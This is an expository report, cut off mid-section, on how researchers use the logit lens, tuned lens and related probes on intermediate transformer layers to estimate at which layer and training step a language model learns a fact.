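# Probing intermediate representations to detect when a transformer learns a fact

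## What it means for a transformer to have learned a fact, and when

Language models such as GPT-2, Llama and Pythia can complete the sentence "The capital of France is" with the right word. They pass the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces vectors of numbers, called activations, that researchers can record. Probing intermediate representations means looking for the answer in the activations of layers before the last one. Researchers use probing to find where in the model a fact becomes available and, by probing copies of the model saved during training, when the model learned it.

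In most of this work, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Researchers test for it by giving the model the subject and relation and looking for the object.

### From a prompt to a prediction

The models in this report are mostly decoder-only transformers, like GPT-2 and its successors. Such a model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding table.

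The vectors pass through the layers in order, and each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at each position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones, so the vector at "is" can take in information from "France". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Each part computes a result from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel, as Elhage and colleagues first did in 2021.

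After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so the values are positive and sum to one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same steps. Each run of the model produces one new token, so to generate a longer reply, software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

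The position to watch in the running prompt is the last token, "is". The model computes the next token from the vector at that position, and attention has given that vector access to every earlier token. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) cites this access in explaining why its probe reads the last prompt token.

Write h(l) for this vector after l layers, and F(h(l)) for whatever the next layer adds. Then

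h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)).

(Strictly, F also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which attention reads.) Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the final vector equals h(l) plus the sum of everything the later layers add. No layer changes the vector's dimension, so a researcher can pass h(10) straight to the unembedding, as if the layers after layer 10 added nothing. The result is a distribution over the vocabulary, a sort of provisional answer. A "lens" is any fixed map from an intermediate activation to such a distribution. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use the term "iterative inference" for the underlying view that each layer makes a small update to a latent prediction of the next token.

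The equation motivates this reading but does not guarantee that it is meaningful. Layer 10 may represent "Paris" along a direction that the unembedding does not pick up. The information may also be at another position. For example, the vector at "France" could already contain what the model needs to produce "Paris" before a later attention step moves it to "is". A reading at the last position shows only when the information arrives there.

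### Depth and training step

"When did the model learn that Paris is the capital of France?" can be a question about layer depth or about the training step. In terms of layer depth, it means how many layers a forward pass (one run of the prompt through the model) must go through before an observer can read the answer. In terms of the training step, it means how many parameter updates it took before the model could first give the answer. Strictly speaking, the model learns nothing during a forward pass, because its parameters stay fixed. Layer depth therefore only tells us when, within the pass, the model retrieves a fact it already learned in training.

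A model can learn a fact early in training even if the fact becomes readable only in a late layer, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a model with 32 layers and 100,000 training steps might correctly complete a prompt asking for the capital of France from step 3,000 onward, because France and its capital appear together often in the training text. Yet in the finished model, a lens might find "Paris" only at layer 27. The model might learn a more obscure fact at step 90,000 that is readable from layer 16. Belrose and colleagues found that examples a model learns late also tend to settle in later layers, but a correlation across many examples does not show that any particular fact follows this pattern.

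Further training can change the layer at which "Paris" appears, even when the model's answer stays the same. Any report of that layer therefore needs to name the checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters from one point in training) where it was measured, usually the final one.

### Four ways to put a date on a fact

Two of the common measures give a layer.

The onset layer is the first layer at which a stated method meets a stated threshold for recovering the correct answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, for example, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) recorded the earliest layer at which a lens ranked the answer token above a chosen cut-off.

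Prediction depth is the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. The measure comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) classified each image from its activations at successive layers, using a vote among the 30 most similar training images. An image's prediction depth was the first layer from which every vote matched the network's final answer. Belrose and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using a lens instead of the vote.

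The other two each give a point in training. The acquisition step is the first checkpoint at which the model passes a stated test for knowing the fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) uses a test that takes the probability of the correct answer's first token, adjusts it for chance, averages it over ten wordings of the question and requires a mean above 0.6. The iteration learned is the earliest training step after which the model's top answer always matches the finished network's answer. Baldock and colleagues defined it this way, adapting earlier work on how networks forget examples.

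An invented model with eight layers and eight checkpoints, one every thousand training steps, shows how the dates can differ. The table gives the top prediction for "The capital of France is".

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, read by a lens after layer… | the | the | a | Paris | located | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Model's output at step… (thousands) | the | Paris | London | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |

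If "Paris" must rank first, the onset layer is 4. The prediction depth is 6 because "located" displaces "Paris" at layer 5. If the top answer must be correct, the acquisition step is 2,000, while the iteration learned is 4,000. Different thresholds can change these values. If "Paris" only had to rank in the top ten, the onset layer might be 2. If "Paris" ranked first at step 4,000 with a probability of only 0.4, a test as demanding as the one Elhelo and colleagues used might put the acquisition step at 5,000, after the iteration learned.

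The repeated "the" in the early layers is realistic. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, and about 80% of those predictions had changed by the final layer.

Neither prediction depth nor iteration learned requires the model's answer to be right. Suppose a model settles on "Sydney" as the capital of Australia at layer 5 and has given that answer since step 2,000. It then has a prediction depth of 5 and an iteration learned of 2,000 for a fact it does not know. It might also have an onset layer, if "Canberra" led briefly at layer 4. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only the factual prompts that the model answered correctly.

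The time between a model's first correct answer and the last change in its answer depends on how much the model forgets during training. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted a learning event each time an image classifier went from wrong to right on a training example, and a forgetting event each time it went from right to wrong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the examples were never forgotten once learned in any of five training runs. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the figure was 31.3%. These percentages do not transfer to language models, because they come from small classifiers that see the same images repeatedly, but language models also show a gap between the first correct answer and the last change.

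Relying on checkpoints also adds error to the estimate of when a model learned a fact. Belrose and colleagues had 143 checkpoints for Pythia 12B, and a change between two consecutive checkpoints can be dated only to that interval.

### Four claims behind "the model knows it"

The date at which a model is said to have learned a fact depends on the test used, and the tests do not all establish the same thing. The claim that a model "knows the capital of France by layer 20" could mean any of four things.

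The answer may be decodable from the activation, meaning that a probe can recover it (for example, "Paris" from the layer-20 vector). A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on labeled activations. But the probe has its own parameters, and it can rely on a pattern that the model does not use to produce its answer.

The answer may be readable through the model's own vocabulary, meaning that a lens ranks "Paris" at or near the top. This requires the information to be in a form that the unembedding can turn into a score, either directly or with a trained map.

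Reading a model's activations cannot show whether the model uses the information in them. That requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for inspecting language models. The lens at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third over the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. When they copied that activation into a run about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

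And the model may output the answer, which is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees.

None of these guarantees the others. A token that leads at layer 10 may lose its place later, as Lincroft and colleagues warn, and information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top token. Failure to output an answer is also weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines knowledge relative to a scoring method. The degree of knowledge is the share of all pairs of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one in which the method scores the correct answer higher. If "Paris" outscores three of four other cities, the model's score for that question is 0.75. The method may use the model's output probabilities or its internal activations, and the two can disagree badly. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, a probe ranked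 the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

### Correct answers without the fact

The opposite error is to conclude that the model has learned a fact just because it produced the right token. "Paris" is a common word and a common answer to questions about capitals. If the model also completes "The capital of Freedonia is" with "Paris", its correct answer for France is weak evidence that it has learned the fact.

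Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much the answers of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, depend on the wording of a prompt rather than its subject. They hid the subject, such as "Steve Jobs" in "Steve Jobs was born in", and compared the distribution of answers with and without it. The two distributions correlated above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. BERT's precision also fell from 30.36% on the standard benchmark, LAMA, to 16.47% on a test set they built so that every answer to a given relation was equally common.

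Newer, GPT-style models have the same weakness. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model can complete with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to locate facts inside it. They judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised. They measured obscurity by Wikipedia page views, which only roughly reflect frequency in the training data, so the counts are estimates.

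When the prompts were sorted by how the model reached its answer, interventions pointed to middle-layer MLPs for genuine recall and to late MLPs at the last token for guesses and shortcuts. An average over all correct answers therefore probably mixes processes that run at different depths.

### Wording and longer answers

A model may complete "Obama worked as a" correctly but fail on "Obama is a … by profession". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. By searching for better prompts, they raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%. Cao and colleagues dispute what such gains mean. One prompt found this way, "x was born in y", scored 40.25% when used to ask where people had *worked*, while the hand-written "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%. The first prompt scored better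 because the answers it tends to elicit happen to match the test set. So a model that fails a prompt may still know the fact, and a higher score doesn't prove that more facts are present. Agreement across several wordings is better evidence, though a model can also produce it by relying on shortcuts.

The format of the question matters even more than its phrasing. Elhelo and colleagues followed facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. A fact that the model has shown in one format should also appear in a second once the model is competent at that format, but in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases it had not appeared by the expected checkpoint. The acquisition step measured for a fact therefore depends on how the fact is tested.

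Answers longer than one token are also difficult to assess, because a lens at the last position of the prompt reads a single token, and "New" could begin New York, New Delhi or New Zealand. Some answers also have several correct forms ("NYC", "New York City"), each with a different first token. Gupta and colleagues found that the layer at which an answer emerges varies considerably with its length. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 on average, and the first token of longer answers at about layer 25. For three-token answers, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, presumably because "City" is easy to guess once "New York" is in the text. The layer at which that last token emerges is therefore weak evidence of when the model retrieved the fact.

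## Projecting each layer onto the vocabulary: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest lens, the logit lens, needs no training. In the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) fed the vectors that GPT-2 produces after each layer straight into the model's own output step. The name comes from "logits", a model's token scores before softmax.

To apply the logit lens, a researcher runs the prompt once, saves the vector h(l) at every position after every layer, and puts each vector through the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax. The results usually appear as a grid with a row for each layer, a column for each token and the top prediction in each cell. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so its grid for "The capital of France is" would have 48 rows and five columns.

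### What the logit lens showed on GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried the method on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and after that came better guesses, which the last layers mostly refined. Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, "million" led for a while before a comma displaced it. (The paper's next word was "billion".)

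The top token is only a small part of each distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final answer at each layer. In most cases that answer was already near the top by the middle layers, even if the order of the leading candidates was still wrong.

A third comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution Q stands in for another distribution P:

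KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v.

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when the two agree and grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that P favours. It is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). By this measure, the reading after GPT-2's first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input token. nostalgebraist at first concluded that the model discards its input almost at once. Readers then suggested measuring the distance from the input instead, which softened the conclusion because the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

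One of the post's examples shows how the logit lens can mislead anyone trying to date a fact by layer. The prompt mentions "plasma" after the words "when people say", and later repeats those words. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time, but the logit lens ranks the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some representation of the word all along, or it could not have copied it. The lens does keep ranking "plasma" unusually high at the position where it first occurs. The late rise at the last position therefore shows only when the word reached that position. nostalgebraist makes the general point in the post that the lens shows only some of what goes on inside the model.

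### Leaving out the later layers

Belrose and colleagues derive the logit lens from the rule that each layer adds an update to the residual stream. Write U for the unembedding matrix and Norm for the final normalisation. For a model with L layers, the final scores are

U · Norm( h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)) ).

The logit lens sets every F in this sum to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = U · Norm( h(l) ).

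There is reason to hope that what remains is meaningful. In a residual network, a layer can easily learn to do nothing, because it only has to add zero. nostalgebraist argues that this tends to keep all layers in the same basis, so that a given direction in the vector means the same thing in every layer. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

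Belrose and colleagues tested the idea of small, cumulative changes on Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers. They compared each layer's update with the gradient of the prediction error, the direction in which the error rises fastest. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly against the gradient. The alignment was weak (the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude) but far stronger than for random vectors of the same dimension. They also found that deleting the first layer did serious damage, while deleting any other single layer barely raised the model's perplexity.

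Neither result fully justifies the logit lens, which removes all the later layers at once. Even if no single layer matters much, twenty of them together may turn the vector into a form that the unembedding can use. nostalgebraist saw this possibility and described a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at each layer. The logit lens would produce meaningless readings for such a model, even though the rotations lose no information.

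### A worked example in two dimensions

An invented model small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. It has a two-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of three tokens and no final normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (−1, −1) for "the". A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the residual stream.

For "The capital of France is", the last layer produces the vector (3, 0). The scores are 3 for "Paris", 0 for "London" and −3 for "the", and softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 95%.

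Now suppose layer 5 holds the same vectors rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The vector for France is then (0, 3). Applying the unembedding directly to this vector gives scores of 0 for "Paris", 3 for "London" and −3 for "the", so the logit lens gives "London" a probability of 95%.

| Prompt | Last layer's vector | Model's answer | Layer 5's vector | Logit lens at layer 5 |
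|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | (3, 0) | Paris | (0, 3) | London |
| The capital of the UK is | (0, 3) | London | (−3, 0) | the |
| The cat sat on | (−3, −3) | the | (3, −3) | Paris |

All three readings are confident but wrong. Layer 5 still contains everything needed for the right answers, because the later layers only have to undo the turn. A researcher can also undo it with a matrix that sends (x, y) to (y, −x). This matrix maps (0, 3) to (3, 0), which the logit lens reads as "Paris". It also corrects the other two rows, but only because the turn is the same for every prompt.

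### Failures on other models

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on several other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models. An extended version of the lens, which also runs the model's last layer before the unembedding, helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show a grid for GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the readings make no sense before layer 21. They found similar problems with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and with the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT.

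On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often the input token. In the running example, the top reading at the last position would be "is" through much of the network. On GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist found that the top readings almost never matched the input. A lens can therefore show different kinds of information in different models. If "Paris" first appears at layer 20 of BLOOM and layer 12 of GPT-2, the gap may reflect how well the lens suits each model rather than when each retrieves the fact.

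Readings that look sensible can still favour some tokens over others on every prompt. Belrose and colleagues call this bias and define its size as KL(p‖q), where p(v) is the probability that the model's final output gives to token v, averaged over all positions in a large body of text, and q(v) is the same average for the lens at layer l. The lens is unbiased at that layer if p(v) = q(v) for every token.

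On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M's final output relative to Pythia 12B's was only 0.0068 bits, even though Pythia 12B has about 75 times as many parameters.

A large bias in the lens makes it hard to interpret the sequence of readings as a prediction developing across layers. If the lens gives "the" too much probability at layer 10 on every prompt, the later drop is predictable without knowing the prompt, so it provides no information about it. Similarly, a lens that generally gives "Paris" too little probability will assign late onset layers to all facts whose object is "Paris".

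A small bias does not prove that the lens is accurate, because the measure compares only averages. In the invented model, each token ranks first once among the answers and once among the lens readings, so the bias is almost zero even though every reading is wrong. The bias would be large if layer 5 also moved every vector by (−4, −4) after the turn. The vector for France would become (−4, −1), which scores −4 for "Paris", −1 for "London" and 5 for "the". The lens would then read "the" for all three prompts, and the bias would be about 6.3 bits.

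In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and to Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 yes-or-no questions about short passages. In every model, the typical reading came within 0.1 nats of the final distribution only in the last one to three layers. Readings for questions with the answer "true" began to separate from those with the answer "false" much earlier, in the second half of the network. A lens can evidently distinguish the right answer from a wrong one well before it reproduces the whole output distribution. For facts, comparing candidate answers is usually more relevant than matching the whole distribution.

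### Adding a constant and a matrix

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues keeps the model's normalisation and unembedding but first corrects the vector, in two steps.

One correction adds a constant. The logit lens replaces the later layers' updates with zero, but those updates may be far from zero on average, and the model may have come to rely on that average. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace the sum of the later updates with a vector b(l), which they learn separately for each layer:

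LogitLens( h(l) + b(l) ).

In the invented model with the shift, the later layers add (7, 1) for the France prompt, (7, 7) for the UK prompt and (−2, 4) for the cat prompt. Adding their average, (4, 4), to the three vectors at layer 5 cancels the shift and removes nearly all the bias. But the vectors are still rotated by a quarter turn, so the lens again gives "London" for the France prompt.

The other correction is a matrix A(l), which changes the basis from the one that layer l uses to the one that the output step expects. Together they give the tuned lens:

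TunedLens( h(l) ) = LogitLens( A(l) · h(l) + b(l) ).

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant. Belrose and colleagues call the pair A(l) and b(l) the translator for layer l. In the example, A sends (x, y) to (y, −x) and b is (4, −4). This constant differs from the earlier one because the matrix now acts first. For France, A turns (−4, −1) into (−1, 4), and adding b gives (3, 0), the vector that the last layer produces. The documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software gives the same reason for using a translator, that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers.

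A translator applies the same map to every prompt, acts on only one position at a time, and contains no attention or other nonlinear step. For example, it cannot retrieve "Paris" from the position of "France" if attention has not yet moved any information about France to the last token.

### Training without true answers

A researcher cannot work out the translators by hand in a real model, so they have to be learned. The language model stays frozen, and only A(l) and b(l) change. For each token in the training text, the model produces its final distribution P, and the lens produces a distribution Q from layer l. Training adjusts the translator to minimize the average KL(P‖Q). In the example without the shift, P gives "Paris" 95% and "London" 5% for the France prompt, while the untrained lens gives the reverse. The KL divergence is then 2.7 nats, and undoing the turn reduces it to zero.

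This objective does not use the true next token. If the model ends on "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, the objective trains the translators to predict "Sydney" and penalizes a lens that reads "Canberra" at layer 20. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything absent from the model's output. A probe trained on true labels, by contrast, can pick up facts from the labels. The choice also makes training easy to set up, because any text will do. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, point out that one trained lens can then serve many analyses, while a probe needs labelled examples for each concept. The drawback for studying facts is that a lens reading, like prediction depth, does not show whether a prediction is true.

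Every translator starts as the identity, with A(l) leaving the vector unchanged and b(l) at zero. The tuned lens is therefore exactly the logit lens before training, and training changes it only if this improves the forecast. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses this to check its software, and reports that its tuned lens with identity translators reproduced the logit lens.

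Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. Training a full set took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. Where possible, they took the text from the validation data of the model's own training set. The choice of text may not matter much. Pettyjohn and colleagues saw negligible differences when they switched to a different text collection in a preliminary test, though they did not study the question systematically.

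An older approach trains a new output layer, or unembedding, for each depth, which Belrose and colleagues avoided because of its size. If d is the dimension of the residual stream, a translator's matrix has d × d entries, while an unembedding has d entries for each token in the vocabulary. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768 and 50,257 tokens, the translator's matrix has about 590,000 entries and the unembedding has 38.6 million. In their trials, a new unembedding also took considerably more steps and larger batches to train, and it often gave worse predictions.

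Some researchers still train a separate unembedding for each layer. *L³* (2026), a paper on a new type of transformer layer, did this, along with a separate normalisation for each layer, and calls the result a tuned lens. Training started from the model's original output layer and made 500 passes over about 4.2 million tokens. Readers therefore can't tell from the name what kind of map produced a given reading, and a lens with 65 times as many parameters has more room to learn associations of its own.

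### How well the tuned lens forecasts the output

Belrose and colleagues evaluated their lenses on 16.4 million tokens of held-out text for each model. One of their measures was perplexity, which scores predictions against the actual next tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the predictions do as badly, on average, as an even choice among 20 tokens.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. Its results also varied less between models that EleutherAI trained independently, so differences between their curves are less likely to come from the lens. It gave usable readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens failed, and its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was much lower than the logit lens's. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens did better both with and without the model's last layer in place, so the translator does more than make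 up for skipping that layer.

Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. After the model had processed "It was the best of times", the readings for the following words became very confident at early layers. They took this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the passage. This is a single example, with no comparison to an unfamiliar text of similar predictability, so it is more useful as an illustration of what early recall might look like than as evidence of it.

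Pettyjohn and colleagues trained tuned lenses on GPT-2 Small and found that the lenses' predictions diverged most from the model's output in the earliest layers. The KL divergence averaged 0.543 nats over all 12 layers, and at the final layer it was between 0.039 and 0.049 nats, depending on the random seed. Some of the divergence in early layers is inevitable because they do not yet contain everything the output depends on. The rest may come from information that is present but that an affine map cannot extract, and the KL divergence does not distinguish these two causes.

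### Representational drift and outlier dimensions

The invented model assumed that layers can differ by a rotation, and Belrose and colleagues looked for evidence that real layers differ in a similar way. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary along each dimension and which dimensions vary together. They compared the matrices of every pair of layers using a cosine similarity that ignores the overall size of the vectors.

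A few dimensions with very high variance can dominate such a comparison. In Pythia 12B, two of these outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate all the others. Outlier dimensions can also distort the logit lens's scores directly. The final normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its overall size, so if one dimension is very large at layer 10 but ordinary at the last layer, it shrinks all the others at layer 10.

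After Belrose and colleagues removed the two outliers, neighbouring layers had similar covariance matrices, and the similarity declined as the distance between layers grew. They call this gradual change representational drift. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones just before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, which decodes every layer as if it were the last.

If translators are necessary because of drift, a translator trained on one layer should still work on layers with similar covariance and fail on dissimilar ones. To test this, "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" applied each translator to every other layer and measured the rise in prediction error (cross-entropy), which it calls the transfer penalty. Penalties were low for nearby layers. Across pairs of layers, the rank correlation between transfer penalty and covariance similarity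 was −0.78, where −1 would mean that penalties always fell as similarity rose. Translators also transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the other direction.

The correlation fits the drift explanation but does not establish it, because layers that are far apart have both more different covariances and more computation between them, and either could raise the penalty. The low penalties between neighbouring layers are still useful for checking sudden changes in rank. If "Paris" jumps from rank 500 to rank 1 between layers 19 and 20, a researcher can apply layer 19's translator to both layers' vectors. If the jump remains, it probably comes from the vectors and not from a difference between the two separately trained translators.

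Belrose and colleagues also found that translators carry over to fine-tuned versions of the same model, a result that matters for comparing checkpoints.

### Lenses for newer and larger models

These measurements date from 2023 and cover models of up to 20 billion parameters, most of which are now of mainly historical interest. Larger models raise the cost quickly, because the size of a translator grows with the square of d. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced it by restricting how far a translator may depart from the identity. They write

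A(l) = I + C · D,

where I is the identity matrix, C has d rows and r columns, and D has r rows and d columns. (They also multiply C · D by a fixed scale, which was 1 in their runs.) With r = 64, the translator can alter the vector only on the basis of 64 directions, and its size grows in proportion to d instead of d squared. The table shows the number of parameters for one translator per layer. The figures for the three smaller models in the fourth column follow from their formula.

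| Model | Layers | Full translators | Translators with r = 64 | Which kind they trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 7.1 million | 1.2 million | both |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 537 million | 17 million | both |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 5.4 billion | 85 million | r = 64 only |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 33.8 billion | 266 million | r = 64, for eight steps |

The eight steps on the 405-billion-parameter model tested only whether the training would run and did not measure the lens's quality. The 70-billion-parameter lenses are usable, but there is no reference to compare them with because Pettyjohn and colleagues could not train a full translator at that size.

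Researchers have also trained tuned lenses on smaller recent models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* used the 2023 recipe of 250 steps to train them on models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Chlenski and colleagues trained tuned lenses on their yes-or-no questions to see whether the choice of lens affected their comparison of models. The choice made little difference, but they used a single random seed and describe the check as exploratory.

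All of these models have public weights. A lens needs the model's activations, and the companies behind the leading commercial models don't provide them to outside users. Only those companies can currently test whether a tuned lens would behave the same way on their models.

### What the training objective guarantees

A well-trained tuned lens predicts the model's output from the vector at one layer. The lens is at most the best affine map, so FAR and EleutherAI's documentation goes too far in calling this the best prediction possible from that layer's representations. The model's remaining layers make a better prediction from the same activations, because their output is the target.

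The guarantee also applies to an average over ordinary text. Questions about capitals are a tiny share of the training tokens, so a translator can have a low average loss while doing badly on them. A researcher who wants to find when a model learned a fact should measure the KL divergence on the factual prompts before relying on the readings.

The tuned lens's training objective does not ensure that its reading shows what the model has computed so far. Suppose that, by layer 5, the vector at "is" contains only the information that the answer will be a European capital. The ideal forecast from that vector spreads its probability over "Paris", "London", "Rome" and other capitals in proportion to how often each is the model's answer. If "Paris" is the most frequent, it ranks first, and an onset layer based on rank would be 5, although the model has not yet retrieved anything specific to France.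 If "Paris" also ranks first at layer 5 for "The capital of Belgium is", the reading for France reflects a general expectation about European capitals.

A tuned lens may also predict something the model has not yet computed. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite the developers of the Jacobian lens, who observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. The Jacobian lens uses an average derivative in place of a trained map. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for viewing and editing the residual stream, reports that both lenses often read an idea several layers earlier than the logit lens. An earlier reading could come from greater sensitivity or from a premature forecast, and the training objective rewards both. Belrose and colleagues developed an intervention method, causal basis extraction, to test whether the model itself uses what the lens picks up.

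The objective also does not single out one translator. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues took a fully trained translator and kept only the 64 most important directions of its difference from the identity. The KL divergence at the final layer rose by 54%. When they instead trained a translator with 64 directions from the start, it came within 7% of the full one, so a different map could predict the output almost as well. The entries of A(l) therefore do not measure how the model changes its basis between layer l and the output, although they do in the two-dimensional example.

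Lenses that score equally well can also give different readings. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a version with r = 384, which has as many matrix entries as the full translator at that model's width. The two did about equally well on the training objective, with average KL divergences of 0.539 and 0.543 nats, but they agreed on the top token only 79% of the time, averaged over the layers. With r = 64, agreement with the full translator ranged from 57% at the first layer to 89% at the last. These figures come from a small model and ordinary text, and agreement on factual prompts could be better or worse. But an onset layer and a prediction depth both depend on the top few tokens at each layer, so two researchers with equally good lenses could assign the same fact to different layers of the same checkpoint. Training a second lens and repeating the measurement would show how large that error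 is.

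## Whether a trained lens reads the answer or computes it

Suppose a tuned lens ranks "Paris" first at layer 12 for "The capital of France is". The model may have retrieved the capital by that layer. But the vector at "is" might encode only that the prompt is about France and a capital city, and the lens might have computed "Paris" from that. In that case, the model itself might not retrieve the answer until layer 20, and an onset layer of 12 would be eight layers too early.

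This objection depends on two premises. The first is that training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the model's output by any means, which follows directly from its objective. The second is that an affine map can turn "the subject is France" into "Paris", which needs evidence. If both hold, a correct early reading may come from a lookup in the lens itself, not from an answer already in the representation.

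### How an affine map can look up a capital

In the invented two-dimensional model, suppose that after layer 2 the vector at "is" is (1, 1) for France and (1, −1) for the UK, and that the model has so far identified only the country. The matrix that sends (x, y) to (1.5x + 1.5y, 1.5x − 1.5y) maps these vectors to (3, 0) and (0, 3), which the unembedding decodes as "Paris" and "London". Undoing a rotation took a matrix of the same kind, so the vectors and the matrix alone don't show whether the lens is changing the basis or looking up the capital. That depends on what the model's own later layers still have to do.

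Real models have far more capacity for this. A linear map can send up to d linearly independent vectors to any targets, so with d = 4,096 a single matrix could in principle map every country to its capital.

Because the map is linear, "France" adds the same amounts to the token scores whether the prompt is about the capital or the language (ignoring normalisation). Suppose "France" adds 4 to "Paris" and 4 to "French", while "capital" adds 3 to every capital city. The scores are then 7 for "Paris", 4 for "French" and 3 for "Rome". Adding the scores gives the right answer, even though no part of the vector encoded the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

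Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether such maps exist in real models. They took the vector s at the last token of the subject, in an intermediate layer, and approximated the last-layer vector o from which the model predicts the object:

o ≈ β · W · s + b.

W is the derivative of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples of one relation. It measures how much each part of o changes when s changes slightly. The vector b is the average remainder, and β is a number above 1 that corrects W, which tends to underestimate the changes. The result is called a linear relational embedding, and its faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which its top token matches the model's own.

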